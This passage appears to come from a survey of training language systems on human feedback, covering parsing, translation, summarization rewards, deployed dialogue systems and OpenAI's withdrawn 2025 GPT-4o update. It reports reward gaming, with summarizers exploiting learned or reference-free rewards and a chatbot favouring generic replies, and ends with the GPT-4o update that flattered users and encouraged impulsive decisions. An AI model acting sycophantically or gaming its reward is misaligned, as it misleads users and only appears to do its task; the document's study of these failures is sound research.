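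Few people can write such queries, and even checking an answer can be impractical. The database listed 951 hotels in Paris, so a rater couldn't easily verify the answer to "How many hotels are there in Paris?" The researchers instead converted each query into a short list of plain statements, such as that the town is Paris and the user is looking for hotels. Users marked each statement as right or wrong and could consult a description of the map's categories if they were unsure. A script then assigned a reward of 1 or 0 to the words of the query behind each statement.

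Nine users judged 995 queries, with one user per query. A query took 16.4 seconds on average, and most took less than ten. The users marked every statement as correct for 531 queries.

The researchers started with a parser trained on 2,000 questions with correct queries and continued training it on the log. For comparison, they simulated feedback on 22,765 queries by checking them against the correct ones. The table shows F1, which combines the share of questions answered correctly with the share of non-empty answers that were correct:

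| Training method | Human feedback (995 queries) | Simulated feedback (22,765 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parser | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitating fully correct queries only | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| One reward per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| One reward per query, normalized | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Rewards for parts | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Rewards for parts, normalized | 58.44 | 64.41 |

The best method gained about one point from human feedback and about seven from simulated feedback. (The paper's introduction gives the larger gain as 7.45, but its results show 6.96.) With human feedback, it was the only method that did significantly better than imitating the fully correct queries. It could also learn from the correct parts of the other 464 queries. Of the errors it fixed, 90 percent involved the map's categories. For example, when asked for the closest florist, the starting parser searched for retail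 land, while the new one searched for florist shops.

Lawrence and Riezler used normalization to address the small-batch problem described earlier. They divided by the average probability of all the queries in the log, but computed that average with the network's weights from an earlier point in training and recomputed it about four times per pass through the data. Computing it only once gave no benefit. Because the divisor is constant during each weight update, it changes the size of the step but no longer makes the logged outputs compete with one another. They acknowledge that this loses the original method's theoretical justification, but defend it on the grounds that it worked.

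The simulated log was 23 times larger and contained no human errors, so we can't tell from it how much a larger human log would have helped. The researchers also couldn't measure how often users would disagree, because no query was judged more than once. Agreement may well be higher than for translation, because whether a query names the right town has a definite answer.

### Marking errors or correcting them

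In their 2020 study of error highlights, described earlier, Kreutzer and colleagues also measured how much time such detailed feedback saves. The same ten annotators marked the wrong words in some English-German translations, corrected others by hand, and chose between the two methods for each sentence in a third set.

| Measure | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.03 | 0.6 |
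| Sentences left untouched | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Agreement with oneself (alpha) | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| BLEU after training on about 1,000 sentences | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| BLEU after roughly equal annotation effort | 24.6 | 24.1 |

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and about twenty times as many actions per character. With the same number of sentences, corrections and markings both raised BLEU by 0.7 points. But in the time needed to mark 1,000 sentences, annotators could have corrected only about 200, and training on a fifth of the corrections raised BLEU by only 0.2 points. Markings became more efficient once total annotation time exceeded about five and a half hours. The paper's conclusion that markings required "several orders of magnitude" less effort greatly overstates the measured differences.

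Corrections also had less obvious drawbacks. Annotators changed almost every sentence they were asked to correct, including translations that were already accurate and fluent. They could also overlook errors that didn't affect fluency. For example, the system had turned the name of a program, "cadnano", into "Caboano", and the corrected sentence kept the wrong name. Markings are limited too, because an annotator can't highlight a missing word or show where a misplaced word should go. When free to choose, annotators marked 61.9 percent of the sentences, but 60 percent of the annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

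Markings worked slightly better when wrong words had a negative weight. Weighting correct words 1 and wrong words 0, as in the eBay simulation, gave 24.4 BLEU, while weights of 0.5 and −0.5 gave 24.6.

Unlike the 2018 study, this one included a human evaluation of the trained systems. Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each trained system with those of the starting system, leaving out identical ones. They judged the system trained on markings better in 43.0 percent of cases and worse in 36.4 percent. For the system trained on corrections, the figures were 49.1 and 34.7 percent. With so few sentences, the 6.6-point margin for markings could easily be due to chance, so corrections may have a real advantage over markings despite the equal BLEU scores.

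## Rating datasets: summarization rewards that need no reference

Researchers often pay people to rate texts just to evaluate a system, and those ratings can later train a reward model. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, reused a published set of crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 news summaries. Their reward model scores a summary using the article, without a reference summary, and they used it in place of ROUGE to train two summarizers.

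### ROUGE on single summaries

Reinforcement learning for summarization usually used ROUGE as the reward, with mixed results. Of the training methods compared in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but people who rated summaries of 100 articles found its summaries the least readable. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE scores but lowered scores based on question answering.

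ROUGE had a good reputation because researchers had mostly tested it on whole systems. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) distinguishes system-level from summary-level correlation with human scores. The system-level correlation is calculated after averaging each system's scores over all documents. The summary-level correlation is calculated across different summaries of the same document, then averaged over documents. Errors in single scores partly cancel out in a system's average, so ROUGE can rank systems well and still rank the summaries of one article badly. Reinforcement learning needs good scores for single summaries, because each update depends on them. Even at the system level, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found a correlation near zero when the gaps in ROUGE scores were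 as small as those between the systems researchers usually compare.

Böhm and colleagues ran the summary-level test on ratings from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018). The ratings cover 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with five summaries each. Neural systems wrote four of the summaries, and the fifth came from the article's published highlights, which also serve as the reference. Workers rated overall quality on a three-point scale, which Böhm and colleagues coded from −1 to 1. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two for its article.

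| Score | Correlation with ratings | Picks that were good | Good summaries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 39.0% | 42.6% |
| Similarity of BERT vectors to the reference | 0.312 | 44.0% | 48.4% |
| Learned reward, no reference | 0.505 | 55.6% | 60.8% |

Only 41 percent of the summaries rated good by ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, met the definition of good. Ties aside, at most 40 percent of all summaries can meet it, so random picks would be right up to 40 percent of the time. The test may also have distorted ROUGE's ranking, because the 2,500 summaries include the references. If the researchers scored each reference against itself, it got a perfect ROUGE score whatever the raters thought of it.

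Question-answering data from Chaganty and colleagues shows that ROUGE tends to underrate correct answers more often than it overrates wrong ones. Of 1,455 different answers from several systems, 56 percent were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5, while only 1.3 percent were wrong and scored above 0.5. One correct definition of onomatopoeia scored 0.23 because its wording differed from the reference. A reward with this fault errs mostly by failing to encourage good outputs, and only occasionally by encouraging bad ones.

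ROUGE's weak correlation with human ratings of summaries has another cause, which Böhm and colleagues don't discuss. Chaganty and colleagues wanted to measure language quality and left evaluating the choice of content to future work. Their workers judged fluency, redundancy and overall quality, and the description of the task mentions only the summary, not the article. ROUGE measures the content a summary shares with a reference, so it would correlate weakly with such ratings even if it measured content perfectly.

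ROUGE agrees much better with human judgments of content. *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) compared it with Pyramid scores, for which annotators check how much of the important information a summary covers. On two collections of summaries with four references each, ROUGE-1 had summary-level correlations of 0.63 and 0.69 with these scores. ROUGE's failure as a reward on CNN and Daily Mail articles therefore depends partly on having a single reference and partly on what the raters had to judge.

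### A reward model on top of BERT

The reward model of Böhm and colleagues combines BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, with a small network that has one hidden layer. BERT turns the article and the summary into one vector each, and the network uses the two vectors to produce a score. BERT can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the researchers moved a window over longer texts. They trained only the small network on the ratings and kept BERT fixed, because they had just 2,500 summaries and training BERT would have needed much more computing power.

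The researchers tried both losses described at the start, regression on the average rating and a preference loss based on the Bradley–Terry formula. For the preference loss, the five summaries of an article form ten pairs, and pairs with equal ratings do not affect the loss. These preferences came from separately collected ratings, whereas OpenAI's later summarizers learned from people's direct comparisons.

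The choice of loss made little difference on held-out summaries, where the preference loss gave a correlation of 0.505 and the regression loss 0.487. Both losses used the same ratings. Regression had done better in the 2018 translation study, but the two reward models in that study learned from different judgments.

The choice of text encoder mattered far more. With the preference loss, a network that learned to encode the texts without BERT reached only 0.318, about the same as the best scores that used references. Böhm and colleagues also tried a formula that rewards a summary's similarity to the article and penalizes similarity among the summary's sentences. It reached 0.396 with its best encoder. The formula measures content and repetition, and its worse performance than a general text encoder is consistent with the ratings being about language.

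Inconsistent ratings don't explain why the correlation stopped near 0.5. In the data of Chaganty and colleagues, ratings of the same summary varied as much as the true quality of different summaries, so a single rating has a reliability of about 0.5. Böhm and colleagues report five raters per summary. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that raises the reliability to about 0.83, which leaves room for a much higher correlation. (Chaganty and colleagues mention two or three raters per summary, which would give 0.67 to 0.75.)

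When Gao, Zhao and Eger applied this reward model to summaries of several articles at once, its correlations with Pyramid scores were −0.001 and 0.043. They attribute this to the model's design for single articles. Another possible cause is that the model was trained on ratings of language, whereas Pyramid scores measure how much content a summary covers.

The reward thus mostly measures whether a summary reads well to a crowd worker. A summarizer could earn a high reward by writing fluent, non-repetitive sentences about minor details or facts that aren't in the article. Böhm and colleagues report no control model that saw only the summary, so their results don't show whether the reward depended on the article at all.

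### Two summarizers and their human ratings

The first summarizer, NeuralTD, is extractive, meaning it copies whole sentences from the article. It trains a new policy for each article. The policy adds one sentence at a time, choosing among the remaining sentences with a softmax over estimates of how good the finished summary will be. It receives a reward only when the summary is complete.

In addition to the learned reward, NeuralTD received a bonus of 0.5 points for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. The researchers chose this amount after reading summaries produced with bonuses between 0.1 and 0.9.

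The second summarizer, ExtAbsRL, comes from *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018). An extractor selects sentences, and a rewriter rephrases them. In the original system, the extractor got a ROUGE reward for every sentence. Böhm and colleagues replaced this reward with the change in the learned score when each sentence was added. If the score was 0.2 with one sentence, 0.5 with two and 0.4 with three, the reward was +0.3 for the second sentence and −0.1 for the third. After the last sentence, the extractor also received the learned score of the whole summary.

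Five people rated three extractive systems on 30 articles, and three people rated two versions of ExtAbsRL with rewriting on 20 articles. The scale ran from 1 to 3.

| Summarizer | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average rating | Rated best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | learned, plus bonus | 39.6 | 2.52 | 70.0% |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 33.3% |
| ExtAbsRL, extraction only | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 6.7% |
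| ExtAbsRL with rewriting | learned | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |
| ExtAbsRL with rewriting | ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |

In both experiments the summaries with the lowest ROUGE scores got the highest human ratings, and the differences in ratings were statistically significant. These experiments measured success by people's judgments rather than by the reward itself, as the simulations with BLEU had done. The raters also had to consider whether the summaries were informative, which the crowd workers whose ratings trained the reward model had not been asked to judge.

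The extractive comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because NeuralTD also differs from the other two systems in its training algorithm and its use of the bonus. News articles tend to put the most important information first, so the bonus alone may have improved the choice of content. It could add up to 1.5 points, but how large that is relative to the learned score is unclear, because the preference loss doesn't fix the score's scale. The learned reward may also have had little effect, because sentences copied from a newspaper are nearly all fluent and a score for language quality barely distinguishes them. The human evaluation didn't include a version of NeuralTD trained with only the bonus, which would have shown whether the learned reward helped.

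The experiment with ExtAbsRL is a cleaner test, since the two versions differed mainly in the reward. (The new version also had to stop at 1.2 times the length of the reference, so it still needed a reference for that.) The learned reward won on 15 of the 20 articles and lost on three. Part of the reason is that only two of its summaries had repeated sentences, compared with six for ROUGE-L, and the original crowd workers had to look for repetition.

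Twenty articles are a small sample, however; the original ExtAbsRL paper used 100, with three raters each. The rewriter also learned only from reference summaries, so the reward had no influence on the wording of the summaries. Some of the rewriter's errors were serious. When one article said that the boxer Mayweather had been late for a workout and that his opponent Pacquiao had promised to be on time, the rewriter produced "Mayweather has promised to be on time for the fight".

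Böhm and colleagues stress that their reward needed ratings of only 2,500 summaries, while the best competing systems trained on 287,000 articles with references. The comparison is fair for NeuralTD, but the rewriter in ExtAbsRL still depended on reference summaries.

### APRIL: choosing which summaries to compare

A fixed set of ratings can contain many judgments that teach a reward model little. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, let the system choose its questions. Their task was to extract sentences from a group of news articles on one topic until the summary reached 100 words. They trained a separate reward for each topic, because what counts as important depends on the topic and the reader. The procedure has five steps:

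1. The program assembles 10,000 random candidate summaries.
2. It shows the user two of them, and the user picks the better one.
3. A Bradley–Terry model uses the choice to adjust its weights on 200 features based on word pairs. The program then returns to step 2, for 10 or 100 rounds.
4. The program mixes the learned score with a fixed formula that rewards coverage of the articles and penalizes repetition.
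5. A reinforcement learning algorithm builds summaries sentence by sentence. Its reward is the share of all summaries that the new one outranks, so a summary better than 90 percent of them gets 0.9.

The pairwise method from Heidelberg, described earlier, mostly requests feedback on pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. This quickly separates good summaries from bad ones but is slow to find the best among the good. It also uses each answer for one update and then discards it. APRIL keeps all the answers and requests feedback on the summaries with the most uncertain scores. It converts each learned score u into 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) and treats values near 0.5 as uncertain. For example, a score of 0 becomes 0.5, so feedback on that summary is useful, while a score of 2 becomes 0.88, so feedback is not needed.

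Gao and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The users' taste was a weighted sum of three ROUGE scores:

U = ROUGE-1 / 0.47 + ROUGE-2 / 0.22 + ROUGE-SU4 / 0.18.

The divisors are roughly the best scores an extractive system can reach, so a perfect summary has a U of about 3. Some simulated users always chose the summary with the higher U. Others made mistakes, preferring the first summary with probability 1 / (1 + exp((U₂ − U₁)/m)), where a larger m means more mistakes. The table shows the correlation between the learned ranking and the user's true ranking on one of the datasets. The fixed formula alone reached a correlation of 0.304.

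| Simulated user | 10 random pairs | 10 chosen pairs | 100 random pairs | 100 chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.310 | 0.370 | 0.377 | 0.587 |
| Some mistakes (m = 0.3) | 0.309 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.467 |
| Many mistakes (m = 1) | 0.303 | 0.310 | 0.309 | 0.331 |

When users made no mistakes, the system learned almost as much from ten well-chosen questions as from a hundred random ones, but choosing the questions hardly helped when users made many mistakes. The fixed formula was also essential. When the researchers left it out of the final score, no method of choosing pairs beat the formula after ten rounds.

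In a follow-up study, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) asked twelve people to compare pairs of summaries with known differences in U. For a pair with a small difference, seven of the twelve chose the summary with the higher U, and for a pair with a large one, all twelve did. The best-fitting value of m was 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 0.64 on the original scale of 0 to 3. This places real users between the last two rows of the table, where ten questions add little. The researchers therefore switched to asking about dissimilar summaries, which people judge more reliably. A comparison took 43 seconds on average, less than half the time people needed to mark the important word pairs in a single summary.

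In the 2018 paper's human evaluation, seven people all preferred APRIL's summaries to those of the Heidelberg method on three topics, but both systems had learned from a simulated user who never made mistakes, so the evaluation did not test learning from people. In the follow-up, seven people each answered ten questions on three topics, then compared the resulting summary with one produced by the fixed formula alone. They preferred the new summary in 15 of 21 cases, an encouraging result from a very small sample. On one topic, four of the seven preferred the new summaries even though these had a lower U on average. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between ROUGE and what the users wanted.

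APRIL's reward combines the word pairs a user seems to like with measures of coverage and repetition. It doesn't account for the order of the sentences or whether they make sense together, so a summarizer can raise its score by packing in sentences with favored word pairs. The reward also does little to discourage meaningless fragments. In the follow-up, one APRIL summary about the removal of a Berlin border checkpoint ends with "U.S. Army Sgt.", and so does its competitor's summary.

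### SUPERT: a reward without ratings

SUPERT needs neither ratings nor references. It replaces the human reference with a pseudo reference made up of the first 10 or 15 sentences of every article on the topic. A version of BERT adapted to comparing sentences turns each word of the summary and the pseudo reference into a vector that depends on the word's context. SUPERT then matches the words of the two texts so that the total distance between their vectors is as small as possible. The vectors for "storm" and "thunderstorm" are close together, although ROUGE would treat them as different words.

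Gao, Zhao and Eger compared several versions with Pyramid scores for 92 topics, each with ten articles and more than fifty machine-written summaries:

| Text compared with the summary | Correlation, 2008 data | Correlation, 2009 data |
|---|---|---|
| Complete articles | 0.428 | 0.435 |
| 10 random sentences per article | 0.228 | 0.279 |
| First 10 sentences per article | 0.455 | 0.450 |
| First 15 sentences per article | 0.450 | 0.459 |
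| Four human references, using ROUGE-1 | 0.632 | 0.692 |

The opening sentences worked better as a pseudo reference than random sentences or central sentences picked by more elaborate methods, and slightly better than the complete articles. The articles had only 24 sentences on average, so the pseudo reference was about half of each article. SUPERT clearly outperformed earlier methods that used no human input, but real references were still much better.

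The researchers then trained NeuralTD with SUPERT as the reward. ROUGE-1 rose to 0.376 on the 2008 data and 0.380 on the 2009 data, compared with 0.353 and 0.368 for a reward based on word frequencies. They left human evaluation to future work, so the only evidence that the summaries improved is ROUGE, which Böhm and colleagues had found unreliable for single summaries. ROUGE was more reliable here because each topic had four references.

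SUPERT measures how closely a summary's meaning resembles the openings of the articles, so copying those openings is the easiest way to exploit it. Including an important fact from near the end of an article adds little to the score. SUPERT also has no separate penalty for repetition, though a successor described in *UMSE* (2023) added one. Swapping two names, as ExtAbsRL did with the boxers, would probably lower the score only slightly, since both names still have close matches in the article.

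Gao, Zhao and Eger count the unlimited supply of scores as an advantage because a summarizer can train on any number of articles without human help. The same unlimited scoring means that training can find faults in the reward without any human noticing. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) objects more generally to reference-free scores. A system can optimize them directly on the text it has to summarize, as NeuralTD does, and they can favor the output of models similar to the one that computes them over better texts written by people.

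## Deployed dialogue systems: learning from users' ratings and corrections

A dialogue system can ask the people using it for a rating or a better answer. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers in Cambridge, in Montreal and at Facebook trained dialogue systems on such feedback. In the systems described here, the feedback trained a component that chose an action or picked a reply from a list, rather than a model that writes replies word by word. In one case, it did this only by adding examples to a training set. Companies now use ratings from users to train the model that generates the text.

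### Why task-oriented dialogue came first

Researchers had applied reinforcement learning to dialogue since the 1990s, mostly in task-oriented systems, which help a user reach a specific goal. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) worked with a typical example, a telephone service at the University of Cambridge that recommended local restaurants. Callers could search about 150 venues by type of food, area and price range, then ask for a phone number, address or postcode.

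Such a system is much easier to train than a translation model because it can try each of its few actions many times, whereas a sentence has too many possible translations to try them all. At each turn, the Cambridge policy chose among 20 actions, such as recommending a venue or checking that it had understood the caller, and fixed templates turned the chosen action into a sentence.

The other advantage is that success has a fairly clear definition. Researchers gave paid testers a task, such as finding an expensive English restaurant and getting its phone number and address, and a program could check whether the system had supplied everything. The usual reward was 20 points for success, minus one point per turn, so a six-turn success earned 14 points and a six-turn failure earned −6.

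Real callers don't reveal their goal in advance, so a deployed system can't run this check and has to ask them whether it succeeded. Their answers may be careless, and many hang up without answering. Even some paid testers forgot to request the address but reported success because they had received everything they asked for. Earlier researchers had used only the dialogues in which the tester and the program agreed. In the Cambridge experiment, this meant collecting about 700 dialogues to obtain 500 usable ones.

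### A reward model that asks only when it is uncertain

Su and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether the user would report success, and the system asked for a rating only when that prediction was uncertain. A neural network, trained on 8,565 recorded dialogues without ratings, first compressed each dialogue, whatever its length, into 64 numbers. The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an outcome from similar earlier cases and gives less certain predictions when there are few of them. It included a noise term so that one odd rating would not outweigh many similar dialogues with the opposite rating.

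The model calculates a score μ for the dialogue and a variance σ², which measures its uncertainty about that score. The predicted probability of success is

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 1.5 and σ² is 0.2, the probability is about 0.91. If the dialogue is unlike earlier ones and σ² is 4, the same score gives only 0.75. The system asked for a rating when the probability lay between 0.15 and 0.85, so it would ask in the second case but not the first. (It asked more often during the first 50 dialogues.) When it didn't ask, it used the predicted outcome as the reward.

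The researchers trained three copies of the system on 850 dialogues each, with testers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The reward model triggered a rating request in 454 of the 2,550 dialogues, or 18 percent. Between dialogues 500 and 850, testers reported success in 90.9 percent of dialogues, compared with 87.1 percent for a system that used the tester's rating of every dialogue as given. The difference was statistically significant, though there had been none between dialogues 400 and 500.

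Fewer ratings thus produced a slightly better policy, probably because the noise term reduced the effect of careless answers. But the reward model was poor at recognizing failure. Testers considered 204 of the other 2,096 dialogues failures, and the model identified only 52 percent of them. Its overall accuracy was about 95 percent, but always predicting success would have been correct for 90 percent of the dialogues. The researchers also judged the policies by the testers' reports, so the results don't show how often the system supplied all the information in the assigned task.

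In the Cambridge system, feedback changed the reward model and the policy that selected actions, but not the templates. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018), users of another kind of task-oriented system corrected its record of what they wanted at each turn. The researchers added the corrected dialogues to the training set, retrained the system and repeated the process before continuing with reinforcement learning. This addresses what translation researchers call exposure bias, because the new examples come from situations that the system's own mistakes created.

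### Choosing replies for the Alexa Prize

Open conversation has no set goal that can be checked to tell whether a system succeeded. In 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for universities to build "socialbots" that could chat about popular topics. According to *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's account of the first year, the long-term target was a 20-minute conversation, and the teams' systems went live to ordinary Alexa customers. This gave academics rare access to a large number of real users, who could rate a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended.

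*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the entry from Montreal. It contained 22 response models, including fixed templates, neural networks that generated text, and programs that retrieved sentences from news sites or Reddit. Each could propose a reply to the user's latest message. Some proposals had priority, such as the answer to a question about the bot's name. If there were none, a selector, the only part trained on human feedback, scored the candidates and chose one.

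One of the two sources of feedback was Mechanical Turk workers, who rated how appropriate candidate replies were to recorded conversations, producing 199,678 scores from 1 to 5. The workers tended to overrate generic replies, which fit almost any conversation but become tiresome when repeated. The researchers therefore lowered every 5 to a 4 for four response models that mostly produced such replies. Even after training on the scores, the selector chose replies that workers had rated poor or very poor about 46 percent of the time, partly because it could do no better than the best candidate available.

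The second source was the Alexa users' ratings of whole conversations. The team trained a reward model on 3,255 rated conversations, but on 1,085 unseen ones its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the actual ratings. Serban and colleagues blame the small amount of data and the many influences on a rating. For example, speech recognition errors annoyed users, one misunderstanding at the end could spoil a good conversation, and some users expected games. The data also left out users who quit without rating, who were probably less satisfied than the rest.

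### Five ways to train the selector

The team compared a selector trained on the crowd scores with four versions trained further, one of which used REINFORCE with the users' ratings. It divided the rating equally among the turns, so a rating of 4 after 20 turns gave each reply a reward of 0.2. A reply got zero if the user's next message was negative. Unlike eBay's translation system, the earlier version of the bot had chosen replies at random with known probabilities, so the team could use importance weights. They kept only the weight for the current reply, because multiplying the weights of a whole conversation would have made the updates extremely noisy.

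Two other versions used the reward model's predictions of user ratings. The last used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each choice, including its effect on later rewards. Q-learning needs to try many replies and see what follows, so the researchers built a simulator from recorded conversations:

1. The simulator describes the conversation by the type of the user's last message, its sentiment and whether it is generic, which gives 60 possible states.
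2. It picks a recorded conversation in the current state, and the selector chooses a reply.
3. The model trained on crowd scores estimates the quality of the reply, which becomes the reward.
4. Another model, trained on about 350,000 recorded transitions, predicts the next state, and the process repeats.

The Q-learning version therefore learned from users' reactions how conversations tend to continue, but its rewards came from crowd workers, not from users' ratings.

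The team then assigned Alexa users at random to different versions in three live tests in July and August 2017. They counted only each user's first rating:

| Selector | Further training after the crowd scores | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | not applicable | 2.86 | – | – |
| Crowd scores only | none | 2.80 | – | – |
| Supervised, learned reward | predicted user ratings | 2.74 | – | – |
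| REINFORCE | user ratings | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| REINFORCE, learned reward | predicted user ratings | 2.84 | – | – |
| Q-learning | simulated conversations | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |

The fixed rule used Amazon's question-answering service when it had an answer and a template-based chatbot otherwise. In the first test, with about 200 users per version, Q-learning scored significantly higher than every other version in a one-tailed test. Based on the published confidence intervals, its lead over the fixed rule would just miss significance in a stricter two-tailed test. Q-learning and REINFORCE did not differ significantly in the next two tests.

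Serban and colleagues conclude that both methods substantially improved on all the others, but the evidence for REINFORCE is weak. REINFORCE scored the same as the fixed rule in the only test that included the rule. The later tests left the rule out, and the researchers warn against comparing scores across tests because the mix of users changed. No live result shows that training on users' ratings made the bot better than a simple rule.

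The offline estimates were also misleading. The team had used importance weights on the recorded conversations to predict an average rating of 2.45 for REINFORCE and 2.06 for the selector trained only on crowd scores, but the gap with live users was 0.06 points. The estimate for the supervised version with the learned reward was 0.94, below the lowest rating on the scale. REINFORCE had learned to favor the safe, generic replies of the template-based chatbot. It also had the longest conversations in the first test, though the researchers suspected that some users were repeating a question, hoping for a better answer.

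### Learning from a teacher's written replies

A reply such as "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" gives a chatbot the correct answer, which a rating of 2 doesn't. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) studied how a question-answering system at Facebook could learn from such replies. The system used a memory network, which looks up relevant facts and then assigns a probability to every candidate answer. Feedback trained the answering model itself, which chose from a list of answers rather than composing sentences.

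The researchers combined two methods. Reward-based imitation trains the model on its own correct answers and ignores the wrong ones. Forward prediction needs no numerical reward and trains the model to predict the teacher's written response to an answer. To make this prediction, the model marks the answer it gave and scales the mark by the probability it assigns to that answer. Suppose it gave "drama" as a film's genre with a probability of 0.9. The strong mark leads it to predict praise. If the teacher writes "wrong" instead, training can reduce the prediction error by lowering the probability of "drama".

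Forward prediction was unstable in simulations where the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on a fresh batch of its own answers. On simple questions about short stories, accuracy over six rounds was 99, 96, 100, 30, 100 and 29 percent. Once nearly all the answers were right, the batch contained almost no criticism, so the model learned to predict the same teacher response every time and lost its ability to answer. Giving each type of response equal weight kept accuracy at about 97 percent. Having the model answer at random often enough also helped, because it produced mistakes for the teacher to criticize.

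In the test with people, the model started with 1,000 questions about films and their correct answers. It then answered 10,000 more, and workers on Mechanical Turk wrote a response to each answer. When it named "fantasy" as the writer of *Coraline*'s story, one worker pointed out that this was a genre and suggested Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman.

| Training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions with correct answers | 33.3% |
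| Imitation, with a reward for every correct answer | 37.5% |
| Forward prediction | 35.8% |
| Both methods, no rewards for the 10,000 new answers | 43.1% |
| Both methods, with a reward for every correct answer | 44.1% |
| 5,000 questions with correct answers | 42.9% |
| 10,000 questions with correct answers | 47.6% |

The workers' 10,000 written responses therefore helped about as much as 4,000 extra correct answers. The numerical rewards added only a point, and they came from the known answers, not from the workers. Most of the useful information was probably in the corrections. Without rewards, both methods together reached 38.2 percent when simulated responses that only said right or wrong replaced the workers' responses, and 47.3 percent when the simulated responses gave the correct answer after every mistake.

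Actual users could rarely provide such feedback. The workers saw the correct answers before writing their responses, but users usually ask questions because they don't know the answers. The experiment with people also had only one round, so it didn't test whether the instability would return.

### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

In casual conversation, users don't need expert knowledge to suggest a better reply. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that collected new training examples as it talked. It chose each reply from about 128,000 sentences that people had written in earlier conversations. A second network read the user's latest message and estimated whether the user was satisfied:

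- If the estimate was above 0.5, the program saved the user's message as an example of what a person might say at that point.
- If it was below 0.5, the chatbot apologized, asked what it should have said, and saved the answer as a correction.

The researchers periodically retrained the chatbot on all the examples using ordinary supervised learning, so feedback changed only the training set. Only 53 percent of a sample of corrections could serve directly as replies. Others were instructions, such as to name a favorite breakfast food, or lists of options. The chatbot therefore learned to predict corrections as a separate task, rather than learning to say them. The same network also ranked its replies, so what it learned from one task could improve the other.

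To ask for feedback at the right moment, the chatbot had to recognize when users were dissatisfied. A classifier trained on just 1,000 rated examples found 84 percent of the cases of dissatisfaction, and 84 percent of its alarms were correct. Asking whenever the chatbot was uncertain about its next reply worked much less well. Even at its best setting, this method flagged nearly everything, and only 39 percent of its alarms were correct. Many messages have several equally good replies, so a chatbot can be uncertain about what to say without being about to make a mistake. The Cambridge system could rely on uncertainty because it estimated whether a finished dialogue had succeeded, not what to say next.

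Hancock and colleagues collected the examples by asking crowd workers to talk as if to someone they had just met. They then tested how often the retrained chatbot picked the real human reply from 20 candidates, where random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time.

| Added training examples | Starting with 20,000 human examples | Starting with 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
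| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 corrections | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

Corrections were more useful than ordinary messages, presumably because each one addressed a mistake the chatbot had made. Together, they helped a weakly trained chatbot about as much as 40,000 more examples from conversations between people, but they raised a well-trained chatbot's accuracy by only 1.6 points. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the retrained chatbot, so it's unclear whether the gain in accuracy made conversations noticeably better.

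Training the chatbot on its own well-received replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3 to 22.7 percent. Training a model to copy logged outputs had worked at eBay, but those outputs came from a different and more specialized system. The chatbot's own replies could improve it only if the classifier could pick out the best ones. This was much harder than spotting bad replies, because complaints resemble one another, while a good reply is followed by ordinary conversation.

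### Thumbs-up data and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Companies now let millions of users rate chat assistants' replies, and train the text-generating model on those ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had, among several changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

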